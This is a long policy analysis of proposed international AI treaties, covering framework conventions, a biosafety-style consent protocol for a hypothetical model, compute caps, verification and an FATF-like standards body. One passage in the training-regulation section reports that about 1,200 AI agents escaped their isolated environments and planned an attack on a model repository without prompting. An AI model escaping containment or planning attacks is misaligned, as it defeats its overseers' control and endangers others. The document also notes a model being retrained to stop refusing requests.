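Villalobos and Maas also want an existing or new international institution to verify compliance immediately. They compare this to treaties on weapons of mass destruction such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose own text includes the duty to accept safeguards. If states reject a full verification system, the convention could start with a basic one that the COP would develop, possibly without a protocol. This could avoid a round of ratifications, but it may also make some governments more cautious at the outset because they could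 not fully predict how the checks they accepted would develop.

Villalobos and Maas's last remedy is for states to make access to their markets conditional on compliance with international standards for risk management, or to reserve certain benefits of AI for countries that accept the treaty's obligations. The nuclear non-proliferation regime uses a similar exchange. They cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, as evidence that economic incentives make treaties more effective. A company in a country outside the convention might also follow the convention's rules to sell to customers in member countries, as foreign companies often do with European Union rules. The incentive would be strong only if the members together had a large market or controlled models that others wanted.

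### The CIGI convention and its nine protocols

In work for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs and colleagues make recommendations that they describe as preliminary. The recommendations center on three challenges that they think no government can handle alone.

They first take up the challenge of producing AI's benefits and sharing them widely. They expect markets to leave many people without access, provide too few global public goods such as vaccines, and concentrate the profits. They cite 2023 figures showing that 37 percent of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in some other regions such as Europe. They also argue for agreeing on redistribution before the gains arrive, because people are more likely to accept and honour such a promise when it does not yet cost them anything.

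Another challenge is to reduce global risks. The paper concentrates on weaponisation, such as the use of AI to engineer a pathogen, and on loss of control, in which an autonomous system pursues harmful goals and its operators cannot stop it. The remaining challenge is legitimacy, because a small group of people in high-income countries now decides which systems to build, although people everywhere may bear the consequences.

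The convention would set the objective of beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity. Its principles would require joint action strong enough to meet that objective while intruding as little as possible on national sovereignty. States would also have to prepare for the worst case while remaining able to adapt. The convention would include procedures for reviewing implementation, promoting compliance and settling disputes, but the only body Cass-Beggs and colleagues would definitely create at the start is the COP. They suggest leaving other institutions to the protocols so that states can reach agreement quickly. Villalobos and Maas want verification in the convention itself.

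| Challenge | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Produce and share the benefits | A. Fair access to safe AI tools and skills<br>B. Use of AI for global public goods<br>C. Fair sharing of the gains from AI |
| Reduce global risks | D. Risks to global public safety<br>E. Concentration of power over AI<br>F. Highly persuasive AI and freedom of thought<br>G. Military use of AI |
| Make legitimate decisions | H. Decisions on future AI that affect all humanity<br>I. Global discussion of human-level AI and of AI that might have feelings |

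Cass-Beggs and colleagues call these topics illustrative. They accept that existing agreements may already partly cover some of them, and that others may fit better in separate treaties. They are therefore less committed to a single regime than the long list suggests.

### The protocol on public safety and security

The CIGI paper describes only one of the nine protocols in any detail, the *Protocol on Global Public Safety and Security Risks from AI*. The paper recommends that states negotiate it early because the worst outcomes could kill millions or billions of people and might become possible within a few years. It also argues that governments will find it easier to agree on avoiding a catastrophe than on most other AI questions.

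The protocol would bar a state from allowing anyone in territory or facilities under its effective control to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised the system. The state would also have to enforce common standards on AI developers and computing providers, and cooperate with verification, including monitoring of relevant AI facilities. Cass-Beggs and colleagues present these as possible obligations and leave the final choice to further research and negotiation.

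The restrictions would depend on the level of risk, which the paper defines as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No common restrictions, though states may regulate as they wish |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence under global standards, which may require outside safety tests and protection of the weights against theft |
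| 3 | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control methods exist |

Five institutions, either new or adapted from existing ones, would operate the system. A political council would set the thresholds between tiers and decide on enforcement. A scientific commission would assess how risky different types of model are. An agency would write the licensing standards, monitor states and accredit the national bodies that issue licences. A laboratory would develop tier 3 systems and do safety research, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

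Suppose a company wants to train a model that might help users design dangerous viruses. The commission would look at tests of similar models and at rough indicators such as the amount of training computation. If its estimates fell partly in tier 2 and partly in tier 3, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would advise regulators to rely on the most conservative estimates, which would put the model in tier 3. Only the joint laboratory could then train it, and only if the agency recommended it, the council authorised it, and the benefits justified the risk. If better evidence later placed the model in tier 2, the company could apply for a licence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues hope this would give developers a reason to improve the science of risk evaluation.

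The council would set common thresholds for AI, whereas the Cartagena Protocol lets each importing state decide how much risk from a modified organism it will accept. The AI controls would also start in the producing state, before training, so they would not depend on stopping a model at a border.

The tiers could adapt to how AI develops. If AI advances slowly and safety research succeeds, most systems would stay under national regulation, and few or none would be restricted to the joint laboratory. If capabilities advance rapidly and nobody can reliably control the systems, licensing would tighten, more systems would move to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful ones.

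However, the system depends on risk estimates that scientists cannot yet make reliably. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that the methods are at an early stage, and they propose no numerical thresholds for the tiers. As a reference point, they mention the usual requirement that a nuclear plant's chance of severe core damage stay below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers have no experience with a new kind of AI model comparable to their long experience with reactors.

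Tier 3 would also be politically demanding, since companies and governments would have to hand over some of their most capable, and probably most valuable, projects to a shared laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that their plan needs an arguably unprecedented degree of cooperation. They think the protocol must eventually apply everywhere, even if a core group of states adopts it first, because one country outside it could still impose the risk on the rest.

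The urgency of this protocol partly conflicts with the argument for postponing detail. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the convention and the first protocol or protocols as soon as possible, and they accept that states may have to act before they fully understand the risks. For catastrophic risks, at least, they rely on rules that states can adjust quickly rather than on waiting for better knowledge.

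### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent calls for international rules on AI favour different legal forms. The clearest recommendation of a framework convention followed by protocols appears in an article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, which applies the form to WAICO, the organisation that China proposed. The article says credible enforcement requires treaty authority, but recommends that obligations grow gradually as governments reach consensus. It also points to civil aviation and telecommunications, where technical organisations draw much of their authority from expert agreement. On this model, WAICO would need both a treaty for its binding powers and a technical process for standards.

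The World Internet Conference report recommends a UN-centred global framework for AI safety and governance. Its preface describes this framework as a set of institutional measures and policy recommendations intended to counter fragmentation and include countries at different levels of development. States could build such a system of institutions and rules with or without a framework convention. The report therefore supports a common regime more clearly than it supports the two-step treaty method.

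Company leaders' warnings about AI made the legal debate more urgent in September 2026. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Either a framework convention or a self-contained treaty could answer that call.

In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the German international lawyer Silja Vöneky more specifically asks governments to start negotiating treaties now. She considers the International Atomic Energy Agency an important model, along with the Antarctic Treaty. The 1959 treaty requires its parties to keep Antarctica demilitarised and open to peaceful research, and to allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. Because it included these duties from the start and gained a protocol on environmental protection in 1991, it somewhat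 resembles the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend. Vöneky also wants rules on who pays when a model causes serious damage across borders. She thinks lawyers can turn agreed aims into workable treaty language, but that the political and social will to regulate is missing.

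## The case for a biosafety-style protocol on advanced AI

Copying the core of the Cartagena Protocol for AI would be a narrower option than a broad convention with many protocols. An advanced model would be assessed before its release, and each state exposed to the risk, rather than an international council, would decide whether to accept it.

A short literature search found no author who has worked out this idea for AI models, and no draft text. Most writers seem to start from other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists international bodies for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics, along with health partnerships, financial standard-setters and arms control agreements. The World Internet Conference report draws lessons from nuclear safety, the climate treaties and the World Trade Organization (WTO). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*,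 from If Anyone Builds It, would require governments to ban the development of artificial superintelligence rather than let each country decide whether to accept it.

Two works on AI discuss the Cartagena Protocol, but neither sets out a similar procedure for AI models. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite the Protocol as one sign that precaution now extends beyond environmental law. Thomas (2024), in *Black Box Biotech*, asks what happens to it when companies use AI to design organisms. The clauses below therefore only illustrate what such a procedure for AI models might contain.

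### Why the exposed state would decide

Advance informed agreement resembles informed consent in medicine, where the person who would suffer the harm hears about the risks and then decides. People in a country without AI companies may lose money to fraud that a foreign model made easier, or get bad medical advice from it, even though their government had no part in building it. The producing state will probably give more weight to the benefits for its own companies than to harms abroad. A protocol would give the receiving state notice, evidence and time to decide before the release.

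The argument works best when the harm depends on local conditions. A model might answer medical questions safely in English but dangerously in Twi, a language of Ghana, and Ghana's government has good reason to judge that for itself. Consent works poorly against a danger that spreads across borders, such as an engineered disease. If Ghana refused a model that could help someone make a virus, a user in a country that had accepted it could still start an outbreak that reached Ghana. Ghana would also need a say in the other country's decision, which a Cartagena-style protocol would not provide.

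A shared registry like the Biosafety Clearing-House is probably the most practical attraction of a biosafety-style protocol for states without their own evaluators. The Cartagena text, as published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, also requires parties to cooperate on training for developing countries. An AI registry might be even more useful than the biosafety one, because a small ministry could reuse more of another country's work. The danger from modified maize depends heavily on local plants and insects, while a model's ability to explain how to grow a virus is much the same everywhere. The ministry would still depend on better-equipped states to evaluate models and publish the results.

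### Does precaution require states to regulate AI?

Article 10.6 of the Cartagena Protocol lets an importing state act before anyone has proved harm. Druzin and colleagues go further for AI, arguing that states already have a legal duty to regulate it because it might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration. They think it applies to AI because it covers disputed threats, and experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. They add that the principle no longer belongs only to environmental law, because treaties on chemicals, modified organisms and food safety also contain it.

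To turn a permission into a duty, Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The judges held that a state's duty of due diligence also applies where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, they invoke the right to life. Human rights law binds states rather than companies, but the UN Human Rights Committee expects states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has yet died. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must also regulate AI developers.

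This argument is plausible but not settled law, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority in their footnotes. In 2006 a WTO panel in a dispute over European approvals of biotechnology products found no authoritative ruling that precaution was a principle of general international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that the principle applied only to the environment. The human rights cases include hazards that engineers understand fairly well, such as a waste site or a reservoir near homes. The Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed precaution when writing about environmental damage and climate change. In a case about protecting particular people from attack, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues reasonably reply that threats to a whole society need a broader test, but this extends the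 case law to a new kind of threat.

They also want developers, who hold most of the information, to prove that a model is safe before selling it. They admit that this reading of precaution does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

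Even if the whole argument succeeds, it mainly supports a duty on the producing state to regulate its own companies and share information with other states. It does not give a receiving state the right to refuse a model, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. However, supporters of a protocol may not need the general duty, because states that ratified a clause like Article 10.6 would accept precaution by treaty, whatever general law requires. A weaker reading of the precautionary principle, which justifies restrictions without requiring them, could also help a state defend a refusal under trade law. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

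Critics also object to precaution on economic grounds. John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, would postpone regulating existential risk until regulators know more, arguing that AI's benefits are certain and the risk is not. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This reply covers only catastrophes, so it is little help to a government that wants to hold back a model because it makes mistakes in hospital letters.

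The biosafety record is also a warning. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk appropriate science based innovation regulations*, call the Protocol one of the biggest barriers to biotechnological innovation, especially for food-insecure countries, and say that scientists now agree on the safety of agricultural biotechnology products. If they are right, governments stayed cautious after the original reason had gone. Advanced AI has no comparable record of safe use, so this is a weak argument against precaution now, but a better one for making restrictions expire unless a government renews them.

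A drafter who followed the Protocol would also take on its unresolved political disputes. Shortly after the negotiations, Falkner (2000) considered the Protocol in many ways an inconclusive compromise between exporters and importers that was unlikely to prevent future tension.

### An illustrative protocol, clause by clause

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model called Lapwing using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It wants to sell access in Ghana from servers in its home country and may publish the weights later. Both countries have ratified a hypothetical AI protocol that follows the text of the Cartagena Protocol as closely as possible.

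The Cartagena Protocol's definition of a regulated organism depends on how people made it, and a compute threshold would similarly define a regulated AI model by how it was trained. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with such a threshold for development. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the European Union already treats general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk and requires adversarial testing and incident reporting for them. The same survey covers China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which has five risk tiers and places AI for designing pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" tier. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, also favours tiers, partly to spare minor applications. Drafters must choose between a compute threshold, which is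 fairly simple to state but only loosely related to danger, and risk tiers, which depend on judgements of danger that governments may dispute. If they choose a threshold, they must also decide whether derivative models count, since further training may use only a small fraction of the original computation.

Article 7 of the Cartagena Protocol applies before the first intentional movement of an organism across a border. Lapwing's weights stay in the producing state while the company sells access, so the drafters replace "movement" with "making the model available to users in a party's territory". They could have set the trigger at the start of training or at the company's first internal use. Either would cover dangers that arise before release, but would give foreign governments a say over work inside the producing state.

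Lapwing would probably not qualify for the Cartagena consent procedure's exemption for "contained use", though the company might argue that it does because the weights never leave a guarded data centre. Containment has to limit an organism's impact on the outside world as well as its contact with it, and a public AI service is meant to have an impact. The drafters would still have to say when an update makes Lapwing a new model that needs a new notice.

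Under Article 8 of the Cartagena Protocol, the exporting state gives notice or requires the exporter to do so. Drafters of an AI protocol must choose whether notice comes from the developer, which knows the model, or from the firm that builds it into a product, which knows how it will be used. A Ghanaian bank, for example, might use the hypothetical model Lapwing only through another company's customer-service program. In this example, Lapwing's developer notifies Ghana's authority on 1 March 2027, and the developer's home state punishes false statements in the notice.

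**Contents of the notice.** Most items in the Cartagena notice have an equivalent for AI, but some lose much of their value.

| Item in the Cartagena notice | Equivalent for Lapwing | Problem for the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identity of the organism | Name, version and a short code calculated from the weights | The code changes if anyone alters the weights |
| Parent and donor organisms | Earlier models and training data | The company may not know which data led to which ability |
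| Modification and technique | Training method, computation and training to refuse requests | Much of this may be a trade secret |
| Intended use | Writing, coding, research, customer service and much else | An assessor can do little with an open-ended list |
| Quantity | Expected number of users | The figure means little once anyone can copy the weights |
| Existing risk assessment | The company's test results | The treaty must say which tests it requires |
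| Safe handling and emergency plans | Monitoring, blocked uses and a way to shut off access | These work only while the company controls the model |
| Legal status in the exporting state | Whether the home state permits release | The home state may have no approval procedure |

The drafters must also decide how much of the notice to make public. Under Article 21, nobody may keep the summary of a risk assessment confidential. That is sensible for a modified crop, but a summary of how Lapwing helped a tester design a virus might help someone else do the same. A restricted annex for governments would reduce this danger, but it would also reduce outside scrutiny.

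Ghana has to make sure that someone assesses Lapwing. If its authority has no evaluators, the drafters could let it rely on the company's report, another government's assessment or an international team.

Assessors also need a baseline, because Annex III compares a modified organism with its unmodified parent. Lapwing's baseline could be the company's previous model, the models already on sale, or what a person can find with a search engine. If assessors compare each new model only with the previous one, the total risk could grow even though each step looks acceptable.

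Under the Cartagena deadlines, Ghana has until 30 May 2027 to acknowledge the notice and until 26 November to decide. By then the company may have a successor model ready. A shorter deadline would suit the pace of releases but give a small authority less time to understand the evidence. The drafters might therefore reserve it for models similar to one the authority has already approved.

Suppose a company notifies Ghana that it wants to offer its AI model, Lapwing, there. Ghana acknowledges the notice but misses the November deadline for a decision. Under a rule copied from the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the company still has no consent, so Ghanaian schools and businesses go without the model for as long as their government delays. If silence counted as consent, a company could gain access by sending small authorities more notices than they could handle. A compromise might be to let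 states waive the procedure in advance for certain models, as Article 13 of the protocol does for organisms. In this example, Ghana approves Lapwing on 13 December, but only through the company's servers and on condition that the company tests the model's medical answers in Twi.

Suppose that in March 2028 researchers discover a way to make Lapwing give detailed help with producing a toxin. Ghana can review and change its decision, as under Article 12. The company can then close the service to Ghanaian users or try to fix the fault. But Article 12 does not oblige an exporter to report new evidence against its own product. The drafters of an AI protocol would have to decide whether to add that duty, and how serious an incident must be to trigger it.

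Ghana posts its decisions and the reasons for them in a registry like the Biosafety Clearing-House. The drafters must decide whether other states can adopt an assessment as their own or only read it. Automatic recognition would save small authorities a lot of work, but it might encourage companies to seek the most lenient assessor first.

### When the company publishes the weights

In June 2028 the company fixes the fault and wants to publish Lapwing's weights on a website in its home country. The copied clauses now resolve fewer questions.

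| Event | Result under the copied clauses |
|---|---|
| The company plans to publish | It probably needs a new decision, because Ghana approved only access through servers |
| Ghana refuses and forty other states approve | **No answer** on whether one refusal prevents publication everywhere |
| The company publishes, and a student in Ghana downloads the weights | Possibly an illegal movement, but **no answer** on whether the company, the website or the student is the exporter |
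| Ghana asks the home state to remove the model | Article 25 provides for return or destruction, which cannot undo copying |
| A developer in a third country trains Lapwing to stop refusing requests and publishes the result | **No answer** unless the treaty covers derivative models, and then the developer may be anonymous |

The Cartagena procedure assumes that an exporter can send seed to one country and withhold it from another, so it has no voting rule for releases that reach every country at once. Publishing model weights online is closer to that kind of release. The drafters of an AI protocol could let any party prevent it, require approval from a certain share of parties, or ask only for advance notice. A veto for each state would give any single government power over research and business everywhere, while requiring only notice would abandon the principle of consent.

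Article 17 may be more useful here than the consent procedure. When a state learns of a release that may lead to a harmful organism unintentionally crossing a border, it must immediately alert and consult the affected countries. Unlike most of the Protocol's rules on cross-border movement, Article 17 also covers movements between parties and non-parties. An AI version could apply when someone steals model weights and posts them online. Other governments could then warn hospitals, banks or laboratories before people began to misuse the weights, though the rule would not recover the copies.

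### Organisms that AI designs

Part of this subject needs no new treaty. Suppose researchers use a model to generate a new DNA sequence, then use modern biotechnology to insert it into a bacterium. The bacterium is a living modified organism (LMO), whether the sequence came from a person or a computer. Sending it abroad for release into the environment would therefore require advance informed agreement, as it would for any other LMO.

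The model itself cannot be a living modified organism, because it is not alive. The definition also excludes a computer file containing the sequence and a purified protein. This is a considerable gap in practice, since many of the companies Thomas describes use AI to design proteins.

Thomas wrote *Black Box Biotech* for the African Centre for Biodiversity, which campaigns against corporate expansion in African food and farming, and the ETC Group, another campaign organisation, reviewed the text. Thomas argues that even where the Protocol applies, AI design undermines it. A human engineer usually selects a known gene for a reason she can explain, but a generative model builds a new sequence from patterns in thousands or millions of others and cannot show where that sequence came from or why it was chosen. Thomas says assessors may therefore lack information they need. He also warns that AI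 could bring regulators a flood of new organisms to assess.

Thomas is right that an AI-generated sequence may not have a donor organism, which the Cartagena notice is meant to identify. His point about the designer's reasons is weaker, because an Annex III assessment covers what the inserted material does and how the organism differs from its parent. A laboratory can study both without knowing why anyone chose the sequence, though it may have less experience with similar genes to draw on. The flood of applications would come only if the design tools work well, which Thomas himself doubts.

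Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have considered extending its work beyond organisms to AI. Thomas reports that an expert group under the convention advised them to consider "effective and equitable governance arrangements" for AI data sets, foundation models and biological design tools. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, so this could bring some general-purpose AI within the convention's scope. But at a scientific meeting in Nairobi in May 2024, a small group of countries wanted to end the process that produced this advice. Delegates kept a proposal for further study of AI and left much of the text in brackets, meaning it was not yet agreed.

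The convention's parties have a recent biosafety mandate in Target 17 of the global biodiversity framework, which 196 governments adopted in 2022. The target covers biosafety measures and the handling of biotechnology and its benefits, according to *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals*, an industry perspective by Keiper and Atanassova of the chemical company BASF. The parties could probably use this mandate to study a model that designs microbes. Extending it to the same model's use in fraud or cyberattacks would be much harder, because those uses have little to do with biodiversity.

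## The case for a single detailed treaty, and for standards without a treaty

A broad convention would leave most limits on AI to later protocols, and a biosafety-style protocol would let each receiving state refuse a model that a company has already built. Some writers think both approaches would restrict AI too late. One group wants a self-contained treaty that restricts the training of advanced models from the day it enters into force. Another expects no such treaty soon and wants a new organisation to write safety standards that governments put into their own law.

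### A treaty with the power to halt training

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty", which they think would need both the United States and China to be effective. Developers could keep building models above a compute threshold only if they passed audits. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

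Much of the work would fall to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up to test advanced models. They would set the threshold, decide how to count the computation and revise the rules as training methods change. The proposal gives no figure for the threshold, and the earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand.

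The institutes, or other public bodies, would test a model at intervals during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings, such as the weights. The developer would have to convince them that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. They could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks stay below a set level. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure that development paused.

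Accredited private firms could audit the developer itself. A security audit would check whether an intruder could steal the weights, source code or training data. A governance audit would cover risk procedures, emergency plans and staff attitudes, much as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) teams interview workers at nuclear plants.

To find undeclared training runs, governments would make cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computation each one uses. Customs and financial records would help show where chips go, and satellite images and electricity use could reveal large data centres. Inspectors could visit routinely or on suspicion. Chips that report their own location or activity might also help, but engineers still have to show that this works.

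The weakest part is probably the test that a pause depends on. The three writers accept that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Two institutes could therefore disagree about whether the same results justify a pause.

Trust between the institutes is also a problem. For security reasons, an institute may get deep access only to models developed by companies in its own country, so other governments would have to accept its findings. Those findings may depend on national politics. Under President Trump, the American institute has shifted its focus from safety towards national security and competition, according to Ramos's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. Chinese and American negotiators might each reasonably ask why they should rely on the other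 country's institute to judge that country's models.

### The 2023 draft for a compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier and much stricter proposal, written as a complete treaty of fourteen articles. Its parties would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would regulate systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also ban human-level AI, regardless of how much computation it took. An annual conference in Geneva would review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

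The cap is a tenth of the level at which the European Union now presumes systemic risk. A government that ratified the draft today would probably have to withdraw models that its citizens already use at work. The 2025 proposal avoids this problem because it doesn't set a numerical cap or ban any model in advance.

Miotti's treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. This is very fast, but two countries without AI companies could bring it into force without stopping any training runs. The parties would also only promise to negotiate in good faith on two difficult matters, an agency to enforce the treaty and a protocol to let independent evaluators investigate inside their borders. Villalobos and Maas's broad convention would be more complete on this point, because it would have an institution to verify compliance from the start.

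A firm limit still has supporters. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a July proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research foundation, to delay developing superintelligence until 2040.

### When the limits should end

Before a government gives up a valuable technology, it will want to know when it can take it up again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for an answer in arms-control and environmental treaties, including the main nuclear agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties. None of them sets out criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can lapse. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

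Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training computation, while some non-signatories retain a weaker ability to build advanced models. No signatory can switch off another's data centres, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke then compares several conditions for raising the cap by how accurately they track the danger, whether states can verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent.

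A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Companies that expected the cap to lapse could also spend the remaining time preparing for a much larger training run. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, though experts do not agree on how much progress is enough. A long period without accidents could mislead governments, since good behaviour by models below the cap is poor evidence of how models above it would behave. Someone who wanted to keep the cap might also cause an accident on purpose.

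Finke recommends an initial five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. The fastest any leading AI data centre has been built is around four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the rival could start training. Four months is fairly short compared with the notice periods in other treaties. It might persuade a nervous government to sign, but it would give the other signatories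 little warning if that government left. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building such models.

This plan reverses the order of the ozone treaties by applying the limits immediately and having the parties work out later how to lift them. The reason is that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. If that is right, supporters of a framework convention can still defend postponing detail, but they need to explain why the limits in particular should be postponed.

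### Why regulate training, and what arms control can teach

These proposals concentrate on training because governments have the most control at that stage. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and which authorities can detect, count and withhold. A ban on selling a model comes too late if someone has already stolen or published its weights. Whether the amount of computation used in training identifies the right models is a separate problem.

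A model can also cause harm before it becomes a product. Trager (2026) describes in *Foreign Affairs* how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environments and planned an attack on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, without human prompting. Rules on imports would not have prevented this.

Arms control has a similar logic, since inspectors watch the factories and materials that a weapon requires. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security regimes for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its main lesson is that a prohibition needs verification, as the contrast between chemical and biological weapons illustrates.

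Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors can start within twelve hours of notice, and the suspected state may not refuse them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system. The Soviet Union belonged to it but still ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. The programme had more than 50,000 employees, and Western governments learned its size from defectors.

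Inspection powers also don't guarantee that inspectors will find violations. The IAEA could inspect Iran, but an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. A training run might be easier to hide than a nuclear plant if a developer could spread it over several ordinary data centres.

Detection also does little without enforcement. The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation report serious violations to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block any response. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Council, although the organisation did suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021.

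A treaty between two rivals avoids such a vote but can break down over an unrelated dispute. Russia stopped inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022, and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty has since expired. An AI agreement between the United States and China could break down in the same way.

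Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI institution might similarly give the leading AI states extra weight in votes. This would make it easier for the United States and China to join, but would somewhat reduce other members' influence.

Supporters of a framework convention can reasonably object that a treaty about catastrophic risk would require most countries to monitor chips and data centres but offer them little in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* deliberately leaves out jobs, inequality and the environment, which may matter more than loss of control to a government without an AI industry. Villalobos and Maas's worry about fragmentation also applies, since a state that helped with this treaty could not count on a second treaty on sharing AI's benefits.

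Supporters of a single treaty can reply that only a few states can train the models in question, so the treaty can start with them. It could still offer other states trade or a share in the benefits, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* rates as the most promising incentives. The treaty would also be less rigid than critics suggest, because the institutes could change the threshold without a new round of ratifications. This reply seems persuasive for the next few years, but it will become less so if computing power spreads to countries outside the treaty.

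A more practical objection is that the few states that matter may refuse. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both Washington and Beijing at present, and says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights, which the model audits require. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that rivals do not need to trust each other if they agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. They would still have to agree on who may check for those signs.

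### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, currently sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In his December 2026 article, he proposes a new international organisation that would set safety standards and certify countries whose laws meet them. A summit or a meeting of ministers could create it by declaration, without parliaments having to ratify it. He thinks this could be done in months.

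His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, rather than inspecting banks itself. It puts countries that fail on a grey list or, in worse cases, a black list.

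Banks do most of the remaining enforcement of the standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Many stop doing business in blacklisted countries because a bank that mishandles a high-risk client may have to pay billions in fines and may lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments. The FATF's membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards. The FATF can also act quickly. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

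An AI body could prohibit the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. It could make governments require outside monitoring and safety evaluations. It could also allow companies to use AI to build the next generation of AI only under strict supervision, and only if they can stop the process. Proposals for national law already include some similar measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises an outline that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published in November 2026. The outline includes risk assessments before training and a government power to block unsafe models, although Amodei rejects a complete pause.

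Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) set out an earlier version of the idea, which explains how standards could have force without a treaty. They propose an organisation that would certify states, not companies. To keep its certificate, a state might have to refuse AI products from uncertified countries and stop sending them specialised hardware. Each member would therefore have a reason to enforce the rules against outsiders.

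Suppose the organisation requires developers to let independent experts test a model before they use it to build a successor. Japan passes such a law, and the organisation reads it, checks how the regulator applies it and certifies Japan. Another country with a large AI company passes no law and goes on the grey list. Members stop buying that company's services. The Netherlands withholds the lithography machines that print advanced chips, Germany withholds optical equipment and South Korea withholds memory. The company loses customers and supplies, and may ask its own government to adopt the standard.

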